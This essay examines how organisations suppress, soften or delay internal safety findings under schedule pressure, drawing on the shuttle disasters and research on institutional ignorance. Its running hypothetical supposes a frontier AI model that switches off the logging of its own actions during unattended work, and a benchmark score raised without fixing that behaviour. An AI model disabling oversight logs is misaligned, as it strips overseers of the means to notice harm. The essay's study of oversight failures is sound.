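# Suppression and delay of internal safety findings under schedule pressure

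## What it means for a safety finding to be suppressed or delayed

A safety finding is an internal test result, observation or analysis suggesting that an organisation's product or operation could cause serious harm. Suppression means keeping a finding from people who need it to make a decision, whether by ordering others to withhold it, staying silent about it or never writing it down. Delay means passing a finding on only after someone has made the decision it bears on, or after that decision has become hard to reverse. Accident investigators have documented both in spaceflight, and the same concerns now arise at companies that develop artificial intelligence, where the developer usually tests its own product and also chooses the launch date.

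In AI, a frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose models. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls its capabilities and propensities. Release means making the model available to people outside the company. Internal deployment means use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems, and it often starts well before release. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model and how it was tested. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

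### One finding, ten days before release

Suppose a company plans to release a frontier model on the 20th of the month. On the 10th, an evaluator finishes a test in which the model works unattended on a set of servers. In 6 of 40 runs, before completing the task, the model switched off the program that logs its actions, though nobody had told it to. Staff rely on that log to notice when the model does something harmful. But the test is new, the servers were mock-ups, and the evaluator cannot explain the behaviour. Her report should go to her team lead, then to the head of safety, then to the executive who approves the release. This can turn out in six ways, including one in which the result is never produced.

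Suppose the evaluator had proposed the test in the spring and her lead had struck it from the plan because there would have been no time to fix any problem it revealed. In that case, the finding was *never sought*. Strictly, nobody suppressed a finding, because none existed, but the executive is just as uninformed. This outcome is the hardest for outsiders to detect because there is no result to leak. They may still notice signs that someone had reason to look, such as a refused request, a line deleted from a test plan, or a test that the company ran on its previous model but dropped for this one.

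In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers at the Kennedy Space Center had asked the Defense Department for images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit. Programme managers at NASA, the US space agency, cancelled the request and apologised to the department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". Although the images were never taken, investigators could find evidence of the request. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that AI developers do something less visible, designing evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It bases this argument on incentives and does not count how often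 this happens. For any one model, however, the test plan would be strong evidence of whether it did.

In another version, the evaluator runs the test and the result reaches her lead but is *never passed on*. He may have told her to keep quiet, or meant to raise it and did not, or she may have decided by herself that a new test with 40 runs was not worth the trouble. All of these count as suppression, though only the first involves an order. *The trickle-down of political and economic control*, a study of environmental scientists in government, treats direct censorship as only the visible form; much of the rest is subtle and spread across an organisation, and the people behind it may never deal with the scientist. To recognise this outcome, an outsider needs both a dated record of the result low in the organisation and everything the decision-maker received, with the result missing from it.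 Either alone proves little. In the Columbia case, the engineers assessing the foam strike, demoralised by then, left a slide about the need for better images out of their own presentation.

A *softened* finding reaches its audience, but in a weaker form than its author gave it. For example, "six of 40 runs" becomes "isolated logging irregularities in an early-stage test, follow-up planned", and the lead could defend every word of the new version. An outsider can establish softening by comparing the two versions, which is hard when the second was spoken. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board documented a spoken case, and its account doesn't depend on anyone having lied. Engineers had described their computer analysis of the impact on the shuttle as incomplete and uncertain, because they had applied the program, called Crater, to a strike 400 times outside the limits of its validation.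 The manager who heard them thought the analysis was rigorous. He then condensed their formal presentation into an informal verbal briefing for the mission's management team, which omitted the uncertainties.

A finding can also be *delivered late*, as when the whole report reaches the executive on the 21st, after she has made her decision. The evidence is three dates: when someone made the finding, when the decision-maker received it, and when she decided. These dates need some interpretation. A report that arrives on the 18th, before the formal decision, is still late if the company has already signed contracts that depend on the launch. Lateness also depends on which decision the finding should have informed. If the company's own staff have used the model since the previous month, a finding made on the 10th is in time for the release decision but too late for the decision on internal deployment,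 which may have been the more important one for a model that switches off logs.

The executive may also read the full report on the 12th and release the model on schedule. This is an *override*, a decision to proceed by someone who received the finding in full and in time. She may be right, since the finding rests on only 40 runs with mock servers, or she may be reckless, but she did not lack information. An outsider would look for a dated record of what she received, what she decided and why, with her name on it. The name matters because it makes a particular person accountable. NASA's Flight Readiness Review, the process that cleared each shuttle for launch, gathered the signatures of all responsible parties as proof of consensus, and the Board concluded that this in effect made no one accountable.

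Finally, the finding may be *delivered and acted on*. The company postpones the launch, repairs the fault, or releases the model without the ability to work unattended. The evidence for this is a change made after the finding and because of it, plus a repeat of the original test, because an announced repair may not work.

Most outsiders have none of these records, only the system card. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points to model and system cards as the place to find records of testing and mitigation before release. California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and lets them do so in a system card. Suppose the invented model's card reads, "In early testing the model occasionally interfered with logging. We have added mitigations." That description is equally consistent with a finding that the company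 acted on promptly and with one that reached the executive in softened form, reached her a day late, or was overruled by her after a token repair. Telling these cases apart requires the intermediate documents, which the Columbia investigators had because a government inquiry could obtain NASA's files.

### Filtering, and a test for it

A manager who leaves a finding out of a report has not necessarily suppressed it. If a company's evaluators produce 300 results for a model and an executive has an hour to review them, somebody has to leave out nearly all of them, and she would be no better informed if she received everything. On the shuttle, engineers expected many anomalies on every mission, so one more was not in itself a warning. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced some of the information lost at NASA to similar ordinary needs: reports had to become shorter as the parts of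 the system came together, and each level had to reach a consensus before the next one met. The sociologist Steve Rayner also starts from the need to simplify when he describes "uncomfortable knowledge", which contradicts the simplified picture an institution needs in order to act.

A workable test is whether the decision-maker, on learning what her staff had left out, would say they should have included it. She would not say this about a result showing that the model makes slightly more spelling mistakes in Finnish. She very probably would about the 6 runs in 40, even if she still released the model. The test is whether she should have had the information, regardless of what she then decided. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, applied a stronger version when it concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have refused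 had they "known all the facts". Finding that an omission changed the outcome supports a more serious charge, but requiring this in every case would be too lenient, because it would excuse any omission when the decision-maker would have gone ahead anyway.

American law has a rule based on similar reasoning. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent (someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal) may need the principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. To get valid consent, the agent must disclose the material facts that he knows, or should know, "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment", unless the principal has made clear that he does not wish to know them. The rule was written for conflicts of interest rather than laboratory results.

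That exception exposes a weakness in the test. An executive who has made it known that she wants no surprises before the 20th could honestly say her staff were right to leave the result out. The exception does little harm in agency law, because the principal gives up only her own protection. But a safety finding mostly protects other people, who have not waived that protection. The question therefore has to be put to a decision-maker who expects to justify the release to the people the product might hurt.

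Hindsight also complicates the test, because after an accident everyone says that they should have been told. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared launching shuttles with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison works only in retrospect, because NASA staff had weighed the risk one launch at a time and had not seen it that way. Applying the test fairly means using only what people knew on the 10th. Better still, the executive can write down beforehand, in a quiet month, which kinds of result must always reach her. Her list can include tests that her staff decided not to run, so that the same standard also covers findings nobody sought.

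### How a deadline enters

Schedule pressure is the negative consequences, for a person or an organisation, of missing a launch, release or delivery date. It distorts how findings are handled because the people who suffer those consequences are rarely the ones a safety problem would harm.

An executive who bears a larger share of the cost of slipping than of the cost of harm may launch when the company should wait. Let *C* be the total cost of slipping, *H* the total cost of the harm if the defect is real, and *p* the probability that it is. If a slip would allow a full repair, waiting is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*H*. With a slip that costs $20 million and a harm that would cost $1 billion, the company should wait once the probability passes 2 per cent. If the executive personally bears a share *a* of the cost of slipping and a share *b* of the cost of the harm, her own threshold is (*a*/*b*)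 × (*C*/*H*). If *a* is 5 per cent and *b* is half of one per cent, she waits only when the probability passes 20 per cent. She need not be callous, because the missed date is certain and will be blamed on her, while the harm is uncertain, comes later and falls mostly on strangers. The evaluator's position is no better, since a false alarm holds up her colleagues' launch for nothing and a correct warning prevents an accident that nobody will ever see.

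Companies do bear some of the consequences of the harm they cause. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the expert report of the same name, describes developers as caught between competitive pressure to deploy and the damage to their reputation if a system causes harm. Fear of that damage raises *b*. On the other side of the inequality, *C* depends on how close the release is. In March, *C* was close to zero because nobody had promised anything yet, so the same 6 runs in 40 would have been a routine item. Ten days before release, *C* is close to its maximum and little time is left for a second test.

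The general literature contains little direct evidence that AI developers suppress or delay safety findings. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which collects what large companies write about AI risks, lists competitive dynamics among those risks. It quotes one company, the publisher Wolters Kluwer, which warns that some vendors may be tempted to "cut corners or skip steps" but does not name them.

NASA's management had set February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, and earlier delays had used up all the slack in the shuttle schedule. When a large piece of foam came off during a launch in October 2002, managers set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, was also due to manage launch integration for the following flight, and she most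 wanted to avoid delaying it. Yet NASA had stopped flights for months over faulty wiring and over cracks in a different component, because everyone agreed that those could destroy a shuttle. Foam was treated as a maintenance problem. At NASA, then, the schedule did most of its damage earlier, when people decided which problems were serious enough to delay a launch.

### Who has to prove what

That classification also determined who had the burden of proof. Normally the people who want to launch must show that the launch is safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that during Columbia's flight, managers instead asked engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. The engineers could not do this without images of the wing. Managers would not approve the images until the engineers demonstrated a "mandatory need" for them, and did not tell them how to do so. The Rogers Commission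 had already criticised NASA for reversing the burden of proof in the same way before the Challenger launch. Spaceflight Now reported that the Columbia board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said at a 2003 hearing that "the burden should be on the system to prove it is safe."

For the invented model, the launch decision depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof, because ten days are too few to prove the model safe or unsafe. Six failures in 40 runs are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate between about 7 and 29 per cent. Had the model passed all 40 runs, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 7 per cent. Statistical uncertainty is also the smaller part of the doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges current methods for evaluating both capabilities and behaviour unreliable, and holds that testing before release cannot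 anticipate every way a model will fail. If the evaluator must show that the model is unsafe, her lead can point to the mock servers and the small sample, and the launch goes ahead, but if the company must show that it is safe, those same limitations delay the launch.

A company also cannot demand proof of safety before every release, because no frontier model could be proven safe, just as no shuttle could. A rule that forbids every release will be abandoned at the first deadline. Gehman's proposal was narrower than the quotation suggests. He wanted the burden of proof on the system particularly where something was already behaving abnormally. A developer could write that into its safety framework months ahead, for instance with a rule that any unexplained interference with logging postpones a release until someone has explained it. The evaluator would then have to show only that her result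 is interference of that kind, and she has the logs of six runs that stop halfway through as evidence.

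## Uncomfortable knowledge and four ways institutions keep it out

A rule that postpones a release after unexplained interference with logging works only if someone accepts that the six runs were interference. That decision often falls to people whose plans depend on the launch. The anthropologist Steve Rayner offered an explanation of why even honest people in that position might not accept it.

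### Rayner's argument

*Uncomfortable knowledge* (Rayner, 2012) starts from the claim that the world is too complex to act on as it is. To act, individuals and institutions build simplified versions of it that must be self-consistent, so they have to leave out much of what people know. In particular, they must remove knowledge that is in tension with the simplified version or contradicts it, which Rayner calls uncomfortable knowledge.

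One of Rayner's examples is the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of South Sudan, who collectively forget certain ancestors because remembering them would unravel their system of rights to cattle. Admitting such knowledge threatens the principles on which a society or organisation runs, but keeping it out can lead directly to harm, or to criticism from outsiders who think the institution should have known. Rayner illustrates this danger with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets whose failure destroyed Challenger. People in one part of the organisation knew the seals were vulnerable, but the decision-makers could not "hear" it until too late.

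*Steve Rayner Speaking Today at CIRES!* (Pielke, 2009) announced a lecture by Rayner on uncomfortable knowledge, with examples from climate policy. These included self-censorship by working groups of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and campaign groups' refusal to consider alternatives to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions.

The argument also applies to a product launch. "The model will be ready on the 20th" is a simplified picture, and the company bases its contracts, advertising and staffing on it. The closer the launch, the more people have acted on that picture. If Rayner is right, the same finding becomes more uncomfortable as the deadline approaches.

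The weakest step is the one from "simplified" to "self-consistent". A simple picture can still contain a contradiction, as in "ready for release, apart from one result that nobody can explain". The need to simplify explains why the executive's briefing omits the spelling mistakes in Finnish, but not why it omits the six runs, which would take up one line. To explain that, Rayner must also claim that institutions cannot act on a picture that contradicts itself, which seems too strong. A doctor who starts a patient on antibiotics while still testing for a virus is acting on two incompatible diagnoses. More plausibly, contradictions make action slower and harder to defend, which matters most when time is short.

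### Four replies to one memo

Rayner describes four strategies institutions use to keep out uncomfortable knowledge. The abstract of *Uncomfortable knowledge* calls them implicit, so an institution can use them without having adopted them as policy. *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) says Rayner ranked them from least to most sophisticated.

Suppose the evaluator sends the head of safety a memo on the 10th. She reports the six runs, admits that she cannot explain them, and recommends holding the release until someone can.

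In *denial*, an organisation refuses or is unable to acknowledge information, even when people inside or outside it are trying to bring it to everyone's attention. For example, the head of safety does not answer the memo, nobody adds it to the register of open issues, and on the 15th a colleague writes in the release file that testing found no interference with oversight.

In *dismissal*, the organisation admits that the information exists but rejects it as wrong or irrelevant, perhaps after a brief look. The head of safety replies that the servers were mock-ups and that 40 runs are too few, and closes the issue.

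*Diversion* means creating an activity that draws attention away from the issue. The head of safety thanks the evaluator for raising an important topic and invites her to a new working group on logging standards, which will report in January. The group may do excellent work, but its remit doesn't cover the release on the 20th.

In *displacement*, the organisation engages with the issue but manages a representation of the problem instead of the problem itself. The head of safety writes that the team has added log interference to its oversight benchmark, a standard set of scored test tasks. After extra training, the model's score has risen from 91 to 97, which is above the threshold of 95, so the release can go ahead.

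Whether any of these replies is suppression depends on who gives it. If the head of safety dismisses the memo and the executive never hears of it, the head of safety has suppressed a finding the executive needed. If the executive reads the full memo and dismisses it for the same reasons, that is an override. Diversion usually causes delay, because the working group reports after the decision.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, applied the categories to a dispute of his own, which was about costs, not safety. In 2002 he and two colleagues published an article in the journal of the American Planning Association, arguing that planners' cost estimates for transport projects were systematically misleading and that lying was the best explanation. The association's press officer drew up an ambitious publicity plan, including a press conference, but withdrew it after internal discussion, explaining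 that the media might portray planners as "among the guilty". Flyvbjerg classes this as denial. When he and his colleagues went to the newspapers themselves, the association posted a comment that called the study technical and warned against being "overly analytical", which he classes as diversion.

Both labels are debatable. The association knew of the article, discussed it and let its journal publish it, so it refused to publicise the article more than it refused to acknowledge it. A comment that plays down a study as too technical fits Rayner's definition of dismissal at least as well as diversion. Flyvbjerg was also involved in the dispute, and the press officer later said that the article had not needed the association's help, which Flyvbjerg says contradicts the messages from the time. His account is good evidence that an organisation restricted publicity to protect its members' image,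 but two readers could easily put the same conduct in different categories.

### When a score replaces the thing it measures

Displacement is the hardest of the four to recognise because it involves real work. The team in the example built new test tasks, trained the model and measured an improvement, and every number in its report could be correct.

*The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2016), which applies Rayner's idea to mathematical models in government, separates displacement from ordinary error. Experience can correct a wrong model, but not one that does not describe what its users care about, so an irrelevant model can do damage for longer. One of the paper's examples of error is the claim by two Harvard economists that public debt above 90 per cent of national income holds back growth. Other researchers traced the result to a coding mistake and disproved it, but governments had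 already used it to justify austerity. The macroeconomic models in use before the 2008 financial crisis come closer to displacement. The paper describes them as all but useless for anticipating the crisis, yet they were used to make policy, and in 2003 the economist Robert Lucas announced that the central problem of preventing depressions had been solved.

The benchmark in the example measures how often the model interferes with the log during short tasks, but the release depends on how often it does so when it works unattended for hours. Suppose the benchmark consists of 1,000 short tasks and the model interferes in 30 of them, which gives the score of 97. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of interference on such tasks is then between about 2 and 4 per cent. The evaluator's 40 runs, which tested long unattended work, gave a much wider range of 7 to 29 per cent. An executive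 who sees the two ranges side by side will probably trust the narrower one, even though it doesn't measure the rate that matters for the release. Another 10,000 short tasks would make the benchmark's estimate more precise but wouldn't improve the estimate for unattended work.

A team can use a benchmark score without displacing the problem if it treats a low score as a reason to examine the model, or a high one as a reason to repeat the harder test. Displacement begins when the release depends on the score, people work to raise it, and nobody checks whether the model's behaviour has changed too. The team can check by repeating the 40 unattended runs after the extra training. If the model still switches off the log in five of them, the training raised the score without fixing the problem. If it does so in none, there is some reason to think the score reflects the behaviour, though 40 clean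 runs are weak evidence.

How the team raised the score also matters. Training on the benchmark's own tasks, or on close copies, can improve the model on those tasks alone, which makes the score a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. When an observation contradicts the score, a team that uses the benchmark as a tool for assessing the model will investigate. If staff instead close the memo because the benchmark is the official measure, they have substituted the benchmark for the model.

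The head of safety can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that the evaluator's mock servers are a representation too, and that nobody can observe the released model before its release. Rayner's first premise is that every institution works with simplified pictures. Displacement is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on whether the representation keeps the feature that caused the concern. The 40 runs kept that feature, because the model worked for a long time without supervision, but the benchmark left it out.

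A deadline still favours the benchmark. The team can run it in an afternoon, compare the result with last year's model and reach the threshold before the 20th, but nobody knows how long it would take to explain the six runs. A threshold of 95 also means that no one has to sign a statement that a model which sometimes switches off its log is safe enough to release. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* quotes the historian Theodore Porter, who called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The system card can then report the score truthfully without giving readers a reason to ask about the runs.

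### Clumsy arrangements

Rayner's remedy is to build arrangements that keep the uncomfortable knowledge under consideration. He calls them clumsy, a word he took from the American jurist Michael Shapiro, who used it in 1988 for the mixture of principles by which the United States selects its judges. In a passage reprinted in *Clumsy solutions to wicked problems* (2013), Marco Verweij and colleagues write that the term was a way to escape the idea that people must choose one of several contradictory definitions of a problem and reject the rest. People accept a clumsy solution for different reasons, or on principles they do not share, and it is usually nobody's first choice, though everyone finds it good enough.

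The theory behind this concerns what the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called wicked problems in 1973. People define such a problem in competing ways, often depending on the solution they have in mind, and they can never know that they have understood it well enough to stop. The logging fault has some of these features. Engineers who could restrict the model's permissions in two days will describe the fault as loose permissions. The evaluator, who thinks the model needs retraining, will describe it as a tendency to remove oversight. If the company adopts the engineers' definition, the reason the model switched off the log no longer matters, and the evaluator's evidence becomes irrelevant without anyone having refuted it.

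A clumsy solution would be to release the model on the 20th without the ability to work unattended. The evaluator accepts this because the behaviour appeared only in unattended work, the head of sales because few customers have asked for that feature, and the company's lawyer because it limits liability. They don't have to agree on what the fault is, but every voice must be heard and responded to, a condition Rayner takes from Verweij and colleagues. Rayner contrasts clumsy solutions with "muddling through", the political scientist Charles Lindblom's term for making policy by small adjustments, which has no such requirement.

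This also answers part of the earlier objection to Rayner's argument. In a clumsy arrangement, each group can keep its own consistent picture while the organisation as a whole acts on several that conflict. But Rayner adds that these arrangements may stay implicit, and that some may have to, because groups get along by not questioning one another's motives too deeply. That is a serious drawback for safety findings. Suppose customers start asking for unattended work in the spring. The head of sales then has no reason to hold the feature back, and unless someone wrote down the evaluator's reason, nobody has to address it before switching the feature on. A developer that uses Rayner's remedy should record why each party agreed, even if that makes agreement harder to reach.

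Not every disagreement is a wicked problem, either. Whether the logging program crashes by itself on the mock servers is a factual question, and an engineer who can answer it in a morning should do so before anyone negotiates.

### Telling dismissal from a fair rejection

A person whose claim is rejected can almost always call it uncomfortable knowledge. Rayner's admirers have used the term freely. *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, the introduction to a 2021 issue of Breakthrough Journal in his honour, applies it to research which found that prominent liberal and environmental advocates helped turn Republican voters against climate science. It says environmentalists blamed a disinformation campaign because they would not face this finding. They might reply that they have read the research and think it is wrong. Calling the finding "knowledge" does not settle that disagreement, because it assumes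 the finding is true.

Pielke, who had Rayner's lecture transcribed and sent it to him as the first draft of the paper, has since suggested that experts also construct ignorance. If so, that includes the evaluator, who chose which behaviours to test for and may also hold on to a view in which her own result is the important one.

The account can be tested where it predicts that equally strong findings will be treated differently. Suppose the release file cites another 40 runs on the same mock servers, in which the model handled customer data correctly, as evidence that the model is safe. A head of safety who accepts those runs but rejects the evaluator's because the servers were mock-ups has not given his real reason. If he gave both results the same weight, or had rejected an equally small and artificial test in March, when no launch was near, he is probably objecting to the evidence itself.

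Even when evidence really is weak, it may be wrong to ignore it. With the costs assumed earlier, the company should wait once the probability of a real defect passes 2 per cent. Suppose the head of safety put that probability at 1 per cent before the test, and thinks the six failures are three times as likely if the defect is real as if the mock servers caused them. This is weak evidence, but by Bayes' rule it moves the odds from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 per cent, so the company should wait. To justify releasing the model, he would have to show that the failures are no more than about twice as likely with a real defect as without one. He could try by running the logging program on the same servers without the model. If the program switches itself off in about one run in seven, he has a good case for release. A reply that names no such check, and relies on the general weakness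 of small tests, is more likely to be dismissal in Rayner's sense.

### Intent and wilful blindness

None of the four strategies has to be planned. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* reads Rayner as saying that socially constructed ignorance comes from the way people make sense of the world, not from conspiracy. Breakthrough Journal implies more intent when it explains his phrase "unknown knowns" as things that we know but pretend not to. The definitions of the strategies allow both readings. Denial includes the *inability* to acknowledge information, which nobody intends. Diversion, in Rayner's definition as Flyvbjerg reports it, means setting up a decoy to try to stop people from creating or sharing knowledge, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some purpose. An outsider can therefore infer little about motive from an unanswered memo, but has more reason to suspect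 intent when a working group's remit excludes the obvious question.

Anthropologists who study wilful blindness, which means shutting out uncomfortable information, have tried to describe ignorance that is neither fully innocent nor fully deliberate. Bovensiepen and Pelkmans (2020), in *Dynamics of Willful Blindness*, take the term from criminal law. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment of the car and said he had not known it was there. The court held that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable". Bovensiepen and Pelkmans object that the law has to treat people as rational individuals whose acts follow directly from their intentions. They place wilful blindness on a spectrum from calculated avoidance to habit, and argue that people move back and forth along it.

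They cite Rayner's four strategies but add emotion to his account, which was mostly about institutions, by applying the strategies to people who want a coherent and liveable world. Before 2008, some mortgage lenders called their own products "suicide mortgages" but did not expect the trouble to spread beyond the borrowers. Mid-level managers who packaged such loans into securities put more of their own money into the boom as it went on, which suggests they believed what they were telling others. A head of safety who has spent a year preparing a launch may likewise sincerely find the mock servers a convincing objection.

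The spectrum is less useful for deciding what to do about him. If intention shifts from week to week, no document will show where on the spectrum he stood on the 10th. Bovensiepen and Pelkmans are more helpful on consequences. They write that when information passes along a chain of people, the wilful blindness of some produces genuine blindness in those further along. The executive who sees a benchmark score of 97 and approves the release on the 20th may not have avoided anything, and may have had no reason to suspect there was anything to ask about.

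## Ignorance that serves a purpose in large projects

A manager can most easily keep a result out of a release decision if nobody produces it. When the evaluator's lead cut her test from the plan in the spring, there was no result for anyone to deny or dismiss. Rayner's four strategies deal with knowledge that somebody already has, but sociologists have also studied how people and organisations benefit from never acquiring it. Most of the evidence from large projects concerns cost and delay, so it applies to safety only by analogy, and in places the analogy fails.

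### Who benefits from not knowing

The sociologists Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin, in *Some social functions of ignorance* (1949), argued that ignorance helps hold a society together. A specialist, for instance, keeps his privileged position partly because clients cannot check his work. Ignorance can also protect traditional values and stereotypes, keep competition fair, and make people work harder because they are unsure how they will be rewarded. A "function" in this sense is an effect that helps a social arrangement continue, even if nobody intends it and it is bad for most of the people involved.

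The phrase "functional ignorance" has no settled definition. Schneider's *The role of the category of ignorance in sociological theory* (1962) asked when ignorance is "eufunctional", meaning beneficial to the system it belongs to. Fifty years later, Mats Alvesson and André Spicer introduced "functional stupidity" for kinds of ignorance that help an organisation run smoothly. Here, "functional ignorance" has a narrower meaning, which is ignorance that serves a purpose for the person or organisation that is ignorant. This excludes Moore and Tumin's specialist, who profits from his client's ignorance and not his own.

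Almost any gap in knowledge benefits somebody, which weakens any explanation of ignorance by the purpose it serves. A missing test saves money whether the project lead avoided it or forgot it. To show that he avoided it, an investigator needs evidence that he noticed the gap and had a chance to close it.

In *Abolish, Accept, Apply*, Thiel and Grabher sort ignorance in projects by the decision people make about it. People produce ignorance when they decide to ignore, forget or hide something. Known ignorance is a gap they have noticed and can choose to fill or leave. Unknown ignorance is a gap nobody has noticed, although an organisation can still set aside time and money for surprises. A project lead who cancels a test of how a model behaves on long unattended runs leaves a known gap, since he is aware that he doesn't know how it behaves. If he also hides the evaluator's proposal for the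 test from an executive, he produces ignorance. If nobody had thought of long unattended runs, the gap would have been unknown, and only a budget for open-ended testing could have helped.

### What a test is worth to the person who orders it

Leaving a known gap in knowledge can be sensible. Thiel and Grabher use the term "rational ignorance" for cases in which acquiring knowledge would take more money or effort than it is worth. But whether it is worth acquiring depends on whose interests one counts.

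In the earlier example, a slip costs $20 million, the harm costs $1 billion, and the executive bears 5 per cent of the first and half of one per cent of the second. Suppose that before any test the probability of a defect is 1 per cent, and that a test would reliably find it. Finding the defect saves $980 million, because the company pays for a slip instead of the harm. A 1 per cent chance of that saving makes the test worth $9.8 million to everyone affected. For the executive, finding the defect means losing $1 million through the slip and avoiding a loss of $5 million through the harm, so the test is worth 1 per cent of $4 million, or $40,000. If she also bears 5 per cent of the test's cost, she will order it only if it costs less than $800,000, so she would turn down a $2 million test even though it is worth almost five times that to everyone affected.

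Now suppose she would bear none of the harm as long as she could truthfully say she had not known. The test can then only hurt her, because it brings a 1 per cent chance of a delay that costs her $1 million. The test is therefore worth minus $10,000 to her, and she will avoid it even if it is free.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this kind of advantage strategic ignorance. *Digitalize and deny* quotes her description of how "unsettling knowledge is thwarted from emerging in the first place", which makes it hard to hold people liable for knowledge they can claim never to have had. Courts that treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge, as in the Jewell case, are trying to remove this advantage, but they can do so only where someone can prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

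Many people who avoid information do not calculate like this. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) criticises research on strategic ignorance for tending to assume that top management has a single intention. The paper treats wilful ignorance as a matter of degree, which shifts with the situation and often comes with mixed feelings. A manager tells himself that something is not his job, or that the organisation has always done it this way, and a colleague's doubts may make him more or less willing to look. Some of this is necessary, since nobody can attend to everything. The paper also points out that most managers have no clear boundary for what they ought to know, whereas professional codes set one for doctors, lawyers and accountants, at least for their core work. Without such a boundary, it is difficult to say that a manager should have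 known more.

*Digitalize and deny* draws on a year of fieldwork in a large Scandinavian public organisation that was introducing an algorithm to sort callers into types, so that staff with the right skills could answer them. The project ran into fundamental problems and did not deliver its promised savings, but the organisation let it continue. With no single person in charge, managers, project managers and employees each ignored the problems in their own way, without agreeing to do so or sharing the same beliefs, so an inquiry that looked only for an order to keep quiet would have found nothing. The researchers leave open whether the denial did any damage, because nobody can be sure in advance which experimental projects will succeed.

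### Experiments in which information is free

People in laboratory experiments behave similarly to the executive who avoids a free test. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had students choose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. One option paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other paid each of them $5. When choosers could see all the payments, 74 per cent took the even split.

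In another version, each chooser still saw that the options would pay her $6 or $5, but the stranger's payments were hidden. They were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, and if they were reversed, the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Choosers could click a button to find out for free, but 44 per cent did not. Among those whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, only 38 per cent chose the even split.

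These percentages come from a few dozen people, but later work supports the pattern. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled 22 articles covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

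The results are consistent with people wanting an excuse to be selfish, but that doesn't fully explain them. Some participants may just not bother to click. Participants who chose to find out were about 7 percentage points more generous than those who received the information automatically, which suggests that people who already mean to be generous are more likely to look.

It is hard to say whether avoidance would be more or less common in a company. The participants were anonymous, the sums were small and they would never face an inquiry, whereas an executive may have to explain her decisions later. But the participants could learn exactly what they needed with one click. A safety test takes weeks, gives an ambiguous result and may postpone a launch, so a manager who would rather not know has much better excuses. The clearest lesson is that an executive can more easily avoid a result she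 has to request than one she is sent without asking.

### Risks that project managers left out

Interviews can get closer to working life than these experiments, though they depend on what people are willing to admit. Kutsch and Hall (2010), in *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management*, interviewed 18 people responsible for managing risk on information technology projects, each about a different project, with budgets from £8,000 to about £1 billion. Kutsch and Hall chose projects with extreme difficulties because they expected to learn more from them than from typical ones.

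The interviewees described known risks that nobody managed. Kutsch and Hall coded 15 of the 18 projects as showing at least one of four reasons for this.

The most common reason for ignoring a risk, found in seven projects, was that it seemed off topic. Teams concentrated on technical problems that were easy to describe and solve, such as a lorry that fails to arrive, and neglected problems with people. One manager admitted that the risks his team identified were easy to spot but posed no real threat to the project.

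In six projects, the people involved could not agree on whether a risk was real. Mistrust was a major reason. One project brought together consultancies that competed with each other elsewhere. The client suspected them of hidden agendas, so a warning from any of them could be seen as self-serving.

Risks were taboo in five projects. One interviewee said his team would probably have identified risks, but that these "could never have been brought to the client's attention", because the client might have chosen a competitor. Another admitted that a schedule drawn up to win a tender was unrealistic and explained, "I didn't want to be the doomsayer in the euphoric preliminary phase."

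The last reason, which Kutsch and Hall call suspension of belief, appeared in six projects. People accepted that a risk was real but would not spend money on it before it happened, because it still seemed to them a kind of fiction. Two interviewees described organisations that dealt with each crisis as it arrived and did not try to prevent the next one.

Of the four, suspension of belief is the most obviously connected with deadlines, because preventing a problem takes days that the team could spend on finishing. The taboo cases count as suppression in the sense used here whenever the client needed the information to make a decision. They also show that a team can have reason to keep quiet before work starts, when a frank list of risks might lose it the contract.

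The study cannot show how common any of this is, because of how Kutsch and Hall chose the projects. It relies on managers' own accounts, and clients might have described events differently. The risks were mostly to budgets, schedules and quality. Waiting for a server to fail before replacing it may be a sensible way to save money, but waiting is indefensible if the first sign of trouble is an injury.

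### The hiding hand

Some economists have argued that ignorance at the start of a project is a good thing. The best-known argument is Albert Hirschman's "hiding hand", from his 1967 study of development projects. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who plan a large project underestimate how difficult it will be.
2. If they had known, they would not have started.
3. They also underestimate how good they will be at solving problems.
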